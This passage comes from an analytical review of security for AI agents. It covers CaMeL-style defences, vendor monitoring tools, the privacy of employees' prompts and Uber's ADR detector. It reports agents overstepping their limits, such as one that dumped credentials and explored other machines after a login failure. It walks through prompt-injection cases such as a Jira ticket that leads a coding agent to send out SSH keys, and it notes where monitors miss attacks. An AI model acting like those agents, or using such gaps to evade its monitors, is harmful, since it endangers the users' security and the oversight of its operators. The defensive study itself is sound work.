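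The database agent and the coordinating agent did not change their plans, but the coordinating agent put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and added an email to the outsider. The system leaked the data even though each agent had followed its own rules.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Protecting each agent individually was effective against the attacks in that test, but an attacker who knows about the gap could target it. The system also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss tended to be smaller with more capable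 models and was modest with the strongest.

Nikolaou and colleagues address a different limitation. CaMeL checks a policy only when the agent is about to call a tool, so a long task may fail at its last step. CaMeLoT checks the privileged model's entire program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of possible steps and uses a standard verification program to look for a path that breaks a rule. One such rule is

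**AG**(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

**AG** means "at every point on every path". The rule requires that whenever the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. If the check finds a violation, the software describes the path that breaks the rule to the model, which can write a new plan. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

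Fixed limits like this rule also block useful work. An agent that pays suppliers normally takes the amount from the supplier's invoice, which is untrusted text. The company would have to make an exception, such as having a person approve the payment or checking the amount against its own purchase order. A detector would let most legitimate invoices through without this extra work, but it would sometimes let a fraudulent one through.

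### Accuracy and alert load

Microsoft's guide, its documentation for the checks, and Bali's and Zoldjalali's articles contain no true-positive or false-positive rates. Darktrace cites a score of 3.62 out of 5 from the research firm Gartner for its email product's defences against AI-era threats, but this is an analyst's rating, not a count of the attacks the product caught. Independent figures matter because a detector can do very well on one kind of text and very badly on another, as Liu's tests of input filters showed. Uber has published results from monitoring its own employees' agents, but they describe Uber's system rather than these products.

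Vendors can reasonably reply that normal activity differs between companies, so no single accuracy figure would apply to all of them. Microsoft recommends that customers first run its protection for local agents in audit mode, in which Defender records suspicious actions but lets them continue, and check its accuracy before turning on blocking. This would reveal false alarms, but to find missed attacks, which leave no alert to examine, a company would also need to plant harmless test injections and count how many Defender caught.

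Even a low false-positive rate can create a lot of work. If a company's monitor checks 100,000 items a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, the security team will receive about 100 false alarms. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take almost 17 hours.

Microsoft groups related alerts into incidents, which reduces the number of separate cases. It also labels audit-mode alerts "informational" so that teams can review them without treating each one as an active threat. But a real attack in audit mode gets the same label, and Defender lets it continue.

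The default rules in Agent 365, Microsoft's central management system for agents, only audit. Scalzi, who writes for the security company Compass Security, recommends a blocking rule for all agents with every protection turned on. This stops more attacks, but false alarms also stop employees' agents from working.

### What the monitors cannot reach

An approved monitoring tool can miss an employee who pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot. Bali acknowledges this "shadow AI" problem and says Darktrace's product detects such use. The first step in Microsoft's guide is to search for unapproved tools. But detecting that an employee uses a chatbot is much easier than finding out what they typed. cloudmagazin (2026) reports that newer Microsoft features can record prompts to unapproved services through the company's network and browser. An employee using a personal phone on a mobile connection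 would presumably avoid both.

Protection for approved tools also has gaps. Scalzi points out that Defender's protection for agents does not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot itself, the product with the EchoLeak flaw. Purview audits Copilot's activity, and a company can bring those records into Sentinel, but this lets the security team search past activity rather than check each action before it happens. According to Microsoft, agents from Copilot Studio get an extended set of real-time protections, while the extra protection for agents from Foundry, its platform for professional developers, is alerts that arrive shortly after the activity. Some features also require an additional licence.

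### The privacy of employees' prompts

Employees may type things into an assistant that they would never share with the security team, such as a question about an illness or a draft complaint about a manager. Monitoring can turn these prompts into company records. Microsoft stores prompts and responses for 30 days under its threat protection plan for AI applications on its Azure cloud. Microsoft staff may access prompts while investigating threats, and the company says it does not use customers' data to train AI models without consent.

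Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI services* describes a setting that controls whether alerts include suspicious parts of prompts and answers. These excerpts can help an investigator recognise a false alarm quickly. Scalzi recommends a similar setting for agents and notes Microsoft's assurance that it removes sensitive information, though he seems unconvinced.

A company can also use Purview to store prompts for other purposes, including investigations of employees who may pose a risk, checks on workplace communications and searches for legal cases. An employee who accepts monitoring as protection against hackers may not expect the same records to be used in a disciplinary case. If the company uses an outside service to check tool calls, Microsoft warns that the provider may process and store the data in another region under different rules.

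On Microsoft's community site, a customer asked how storing individual prompts complies with the GDPR, the European data protection law, and mentioned consent and the duty to collect no more data than necessary. The reply explained where Microsoft stores the prompts and how a company can delete them, but not how to justify collecting them. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the UK government has opened a consultation on whether to regulate workplace monitoring technologies further.

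Better detection can make the privacy problem worse because it can require the company to analyse far more than prompts. To avoid falsely accusing the busy employee in Zoldjalali's example, Darktrace's method needs data on who the employee's superiors are, what those superiors wrote that day and whom the employee usually works with.

Companies can limit the intrusion by restricting who may read prompts and deleting them quickly, but quick deletion also destroys evidence of attacks that nobody yet knows how to recognise. When Aim published EchoLeak on 11 June 2025, a 30-day log would have gone back only to about 12 May. Microsoft finished its repair in May, so the log would have missed most of the period in which an attacker could have used the flaw. A company could keep a list of tool calls and retrieved documents for longer than the full text, but for EchoLeak the best evidence was in the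 text of Copilot's answers.

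## Uber's monitoring of employees' AI agents

Uber uses a system called Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR) to monitor the AI agents that employees run on their work computers. Engineers at Uber and researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Oxford presented the system in May 2026. *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) reports results from two sets of test tasks and from more than ten months of use.

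Most of the agents are coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code, which read files, run commands and call company services. They reach many of these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting agents to tools.

### What endpoint security misses

Companies usually protect laptops with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. It records the files that programs write, the processes they start and the network connections they open, and it sends an alert when this activity resembles an intrusion. If an agent writes a file, EDR records the file but not the prompt that led to it or the reasoning the model wrote beforehand.

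In an example from the paper, an employee asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a task-tracking program. The agent reads the laptop's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers, and then contacts a website. Developers routinely use such keys and contact websites, so neither action looks strange in an EDR log. The actions look suspicious only when compared with the employee's request, because summarising a ticket requires neither. Elastic, a security software company, adds that an agent's commands run under the developer's own account, inside programs the developer started. EDR therefore can't distinguish them from commands a person issued.

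Coding agents' ordinary work can also set off false alarms. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines the security company's records from customers' Windows computers and finds that some of the agents' activity is indistinguishable from an intruder's. According to The Hacker News (2026), in one week of records from June, agents decrypted passwords stored in browsers and wrote to the Windows startup folder, whose programs run automatically. The agents were doing ordinary work. A security team could turn off the rules that these actions trigger, but it would lose some of its best signs of a real break-in.

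Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in the slides for their conference talk on ADR, describe a similar case at Uber, in which an agent could not log in because a certificate had expired. The agent should have asked the user to log in again, but it dumped credentials, set off EDR alerts, found SSH keys and began exploring other development machines. An investigator who saw the alerts would also need the agent's prompt and reasoning to learn that no attacker was involved.

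### The sensor

Coding agents already save their conversations in files on the user's computer. ADR's sensor, a small program on each machine, reads these files and reassembles them into complete sessions. The table shows ADR's four kinds of information for the Jira example.

| What the sensor collects | What it could contain in the Jira example |
|---|---|
| The user's prompts | The request for a summary |
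| The model's written reasoning | The reason the model gave for opening the keys |
| Tool calls and their outputs | The text of the ticket, the reading of the keys and the message to the website |
| Configuration | The MCP tools and software packages available to the agent |

The tool outputs matter most if the ticket contained a hidden instruction, because they preserve the instruction's text. The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence because it may not give the real cause of the action. Uber's *ADR Sensor*, the public version of the program, also records the names of the user, the computer and the model.

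Li and colleagues decided against using a gateway, a program that intercepts traffic between agents, models and tools, as the main source of records. It would require changes to the agents' software, could not handle answers that arrive piece by piece, and would miss the configuration. Uber does run a gateway for other purposes. It says that all calls from its agents to AI models pass through this gateway and that the gateway checks them for prompt injection and jailbreaks. Some attacks may therefore fail before ADR has anything to detect.

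The sensor runs once an hour, and each run takes about 0.2 seconds. In the Jira example, an attacker could have the keys for most of an hour before the detector received the session. Uber could still replace the keys and look for other agents that had read the ticket. The delay also gives an attacker who controls an agent time to change or delete the files the sensor reads.

### A cheap check before a slower one

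A language model, GPT-4o in the published tests, first screens every session. It looks for signs such as typical injection phrases, requests for credentials, permission changes, and steps that are harmless alone but risky together. It is instructed to dismiss only clearly harmless sessions and pass on the rest.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, investigates what remains. It chooses whether to read the source code of the tools the agent used, look up known attack methods or check the company's security policies. In the Jira example, the source code could show what the tool that contacted the website really does. Before deployment, a separate program generates attacks to find those the detector misses, so that developers can add guidance about them.

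In the tests, the first check settled 40.7% of tasks by itself, costing an average of $0.017 and taking 2.3 seconds. Tasks that needed the second check cost $0.029 and took 29.7 seconds. The overall average was $0.024, or $240 a day for 10,000 sessions like the test tasks. Sending every task directly to the second check would have cost $0.031 per task, so the first check cut the cost by less than a quarter. The saving may be larger in production, where a greater share of sessions is probably harmless.

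### Results on two sets of tasks

Uber's own test, ADR-Bench, contains 42 malicious tasks and 260 harmless ones, with an average of 28.5 tool calls per task. The malicious tasks cover 17 attack techniques and include some breaches of company policy. Li and colleagues also used 93 tasks, 38 of which contained attacks, from AgentDojo, the simulated workplace used in the input filter tests.

They compared ADR with three other detectors. ALRPHFS matches an agent's behaviour against 301 known attack patterns and sends unclear cases to a language model. GuardAgent uses a language model to check behaviour against 47 security policies. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a classifier with fixed rules.

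| Detector | ADR-Bench: attacks caught, of 42 | ADR-Bench: false alarms, of 260 | AgentDojo: attacks caught, of 38 | AgentDojo: false alarms, of 55 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ADR | 28 (67%) | 0 | 38 (100%) | 3 (5.5%) |
| ALRPHFS | 17 (40%) | 34 (13.1%) | 32 (84%) | 3 (5.5%) |
| GuardAgent | 9 (21%) | 30 (11.5%) | 27 (71%) | 8 (14.5%) |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 (19%) | 40 (15.4%) | 37 (97%) | 21 (38.2%) |

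ADR far outperformed the other three systems on ADR-Bench, which its own developers built. LlamaFirewall flagged harmless tasks there almost as often as attacks, so its alarms did little to distinguish them. But on AgentDojo, which other researchers designed, ALRPHFS raised the same number of false alarms as ADR and missed only six attacks, at a third of the cost.

ADR also had an advantage on that test because its developers created the malicious tasks from a list of 17 techniques, and its second check consults guidance organised by the same list. A company should give its detector such guidance, but an attacker may use a technique that is not on the list. When Li and colleagues removed the guidance, ADR caught 58.5% of attacks. Without access to source code, it caught 57.1%. Removing the company's policies made almost no difference, which they attribute to the attacks being obviously unsafe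 even without a written rule.

ADR caught all nine attacks meant to evade security controls or disrupt operations, but only one of the five that abused an agent's permissions. These attacks resemble the confused deputy problem because an agent may do harm through actions it is allowed to take, which leaves little for a detector to recognise as wrong. However, five tasks are too few for a reliable rate, and even the overall figure of 28 out of 42 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 52% to 79%.

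The first check seems to cause some of the misses. Without it, ADR caught 80.5% of attacks and raised two false alarms. The check was supposed to send anything doubtful to the second check, but it apparently dismissed several attacks as clearly harmless. Li and colleagues accept this because they prioritize avoiding false alarms. A company with fewer sessions might prefer to pay to run the second check on every session.

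State of AI's *Uber Open-Sources The Security System It Built* (2026) points out that Uber left the 67% figure out of its announcement when it released the code in August. Reports of the AgentDojo result are also a little too favourable. Like the paper, they give three false alarms in 93 tasks (3.2%), but only the 55 harmless tasks could produce a false alarm, so the rate is 5.5%.

### What no false alarms in 260 tasks can prove

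A clean result on 260 harmless tasks doesn't rule out regular mistakes, just as zero flags in 339 tool outputs left room for errors by the input filters. If errors are independent, the highest false-positive rate that would still give a clean result one time in twenty is

1 − 0.05^(1/260) ≈ 1.15%.

At 10,000 sessions a day, this rate would produce about 115 false alarms if the sessions resembled the test tasks. Uber's traffic has grown since the paper. Hu and colleagues report more than 200,000 sessions a day in 2026, which would raise that number to about 2,300. Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, wrote of more than 50,000 in August, so the two sources probably count sessions differently.

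These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. The test is too small to distinguish a detector that raises one false alarm a day from one that raises a hundred.

Security researchers recognised this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system, because intrusions are rare. The table shows what percentage of ADR's alarms would be genuine at three possible false-positive rates (FPR), given its detection rate of 67%.

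| Share of sessions with an attack | FPR 1.15% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 13.9%, as in ADR-Bench | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 87% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.5% | 40% | 87% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 6% | 40% |

In ADR-Bench, about one task in seven is an attack, so most alarms would be genuine at any of these rates. If one in 10,000 sessions at Uber were an attack, then for at least half of the alarms to be genuine, the detector could raise no more than one false alarm in about 15,000 harmless sessions. Confirming a rate that low would take about 45,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms. At the volume the paper reports, Uber collected that many sessions in less than five days, but someone would first have to establish that they were all harmless.

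### What analysts found in the alerts

In production, analysts review each suspicious session that ADR sends them. They classed 34% of these alerts as genuine, 17% as correct but not malicious, and 49% as false. The middle group came mainly from Uber's security testers, who attack the company's systems with permission. Precision was therefore 34%, or 51% if that group counts as successes, compared with 100% on ADR-Bench. These production figures contradict State of AI's conclusion, based on the benchmark, that ADR will almost never waste an analyst's time.

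The false alarms came largely from sessions with a lot of material, such as the analysis of a large codebase. Li and colleagues explain that many were cautious referrals of complicated sessions rather than errors as the benchmark defines them. The distinction is fair for judging the model, but an analyst still has to open the session. The false alarms also suggest that the harmless test tasks were easier than real work. The developers adapted some of these tasks from other benchmarks and had GPT-4 write others.

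The paper doesn't give the number of alerts, so readers can only guess the production false-positive rate. If analysts had confirmed 500 genuine cases, they would have dismissed about 720 false ones. Across half a million sessions, the rate would be about 0.14%, well below the upper limit of 1.15%. At that rate, 10,000 sessions a day would produce about 14 false alarms, and 200,000 would produce about 280. The share of attacks ADR missed in production can't be estimated from these figures, because analysts reviewed only the sessions it flagged.

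### Accidental leaks and a check that blocks them

Most of the genuine alerts concerned exposed credentials. ADR found hundreds of serious cases, in 26 categories, in which credentials had accidentally left the company's network. Hu and colleagues call this the most common problem and say that the recipients included AI suppliers and MCP servers. Anyone who obtained a working key could misuse it. Because these accidents were fairly common, the detector's precision could reach 34% even though deliberate attacks are rare.

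Uber replaced the exposed credentials, but there were soon too many alerts to review by hand, and a credential had often already left the company by the time an alert arrived. Uber therefore added an immediate check using hooks, a feature that Cursor and Claude Code introduced in late 2025. Hooks let a company run its own program at set points in an agent's work. Uber's program scans each prompt before the agent receives it and blocks the prompt if it seems to contain a secret.

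The program uses no language model. It searches for the known formats of passwords and keys, and for text that looks random. The usual measure of randomness is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of the text made up of character *i*. The word "password" has an entropy of 2.75 bits per character, while a key made of 32 different characters has 5. A threshold between the two would let ordinary words through and stop many keys.

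Of the 212 different strings the program identified as credentials, 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. *It's 11 PM; do you know what your agents are up to?*, a trade article, instead reports that ADR blocked 97.2% of the secrets that were about to leave. That would be the true-positive rate, which can't be calculated without the number of secrets the program missed.

Six mistakes in hundreds of thousands of sessions is an excellent result, even if one wrongly identified string may have blocked several prompts. It is close to the rate the table requires for rare attacks. A simple program can achieve it because keys have recognisable forms. Li and colleagues say such checks fail on attacks recognisable only by understanding what a tool does or what the user wanted. The hook may not help in the Jira example either, since the agent could send the keys to a website without anyone typing them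 into a prompt.

### Prompt injection in exercises and in production

Uber's evidence that ADR can trace a prompt injection comes from staged attacks. In an internal security exercise, a participant connected a custom tool to an assistant and used a deceptive prompt to make it run a harmful command. ADR linked the model's reasoning to the tool calls and raised an alert.

In another exercise, the team recreated an attack that the security company Zenity had published. An outsider's email automatically became a Jira ticket with hidden instructions. When a user's coding agent read the ticket, it collected credentials from the computer and sent them out. ADR flagged the injection, the credential access and the outgoing data, and connected them as parts of one attack. An investigator with only the EDR log would have had to guess at the connection. Li and colleagues do not report how many times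 they repeated either exercise, so the two successes do not establish a detection rate.

Hu and colleagues describe prompt injection as "surprisingly rare in production" and credit the companies that develop the models. They recommend no action for now. Their evidence on how common injection is, which OWASP's incident count could not settle, is unusually direct because Uber examined its agents' sessions without waiting for someone to report an attack.

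Uber probably did not overlook many simple injections, since ADR had a perfect score on AgentDojo. But ADR could have missed subtler ones, as it missed a third of the attacks in its own test. Most of the agents in the study help employees write software, so Uber's experience also may not apply to an assistant that constantly reads mail from strangers. The advice to take no action seems too relaxed even for Uber, because its gateway already checks for injections and may be one reason they are rare.

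Production use also exposed a weakness in human approval, which Microsoft and others recommend for risky actions. Some employees approved more than 50 actions in a session, and many consistently let agents act without asking for approval and without a sandbox (an isolated area that limits the damage an agent can do). Hu and colleagues conclude that such approval provides no real oversight. A company could require approval only for risky actions, but it would then depend on a detector to identify them.

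### Limitations

ADR's developers also designed its main test, ran the competing detectors and wrote up the production results. Other researchers can repeat part of this work because Uber's *ADR* repository contains the sensor, the detector and the benchmark, but not the hooks or the program that generates attacks. The production alerts, which would be the most useful evidence for another company, are not public either.

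Li and colleagues acknowledge that ADR-Bench deliberately covers many kinds of attack and does not reflect how often each occurs. They also warn that the detector's prompts are brittle, that a new version of a model may behave differently, and that attackers may try to influence both checks. Uber therefore keeps its models on fixed versions and repeats the tests before any change. These tests would reveal a drop in performance on known attacks, but they may not show how well the detector handles text written specifically to mislead it.

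A large share of alerts come from security testers, so ADR also needs more information about the user. Collecting it would add to records that are already sensitive. Uber keeps these records for 13 months, removes secrets where it can and allows only security staff to read them. Hu and colleagues mention that a significant number of sessions are for employees' personal projects, so the records also cover activity that has little to do with Uber's security.

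ADR's largest remaining gap is in blocking harmful actions. The hooks stop recognisable credentials, but the rest of ADR reports on actions an agent has already taken. Hu and colleagues list destructive commands and leaks of other data among their main concerns, and say both require safeguards that intervene before the agent acts. A detector that takes half a minute to investigate a session would be slow for that.
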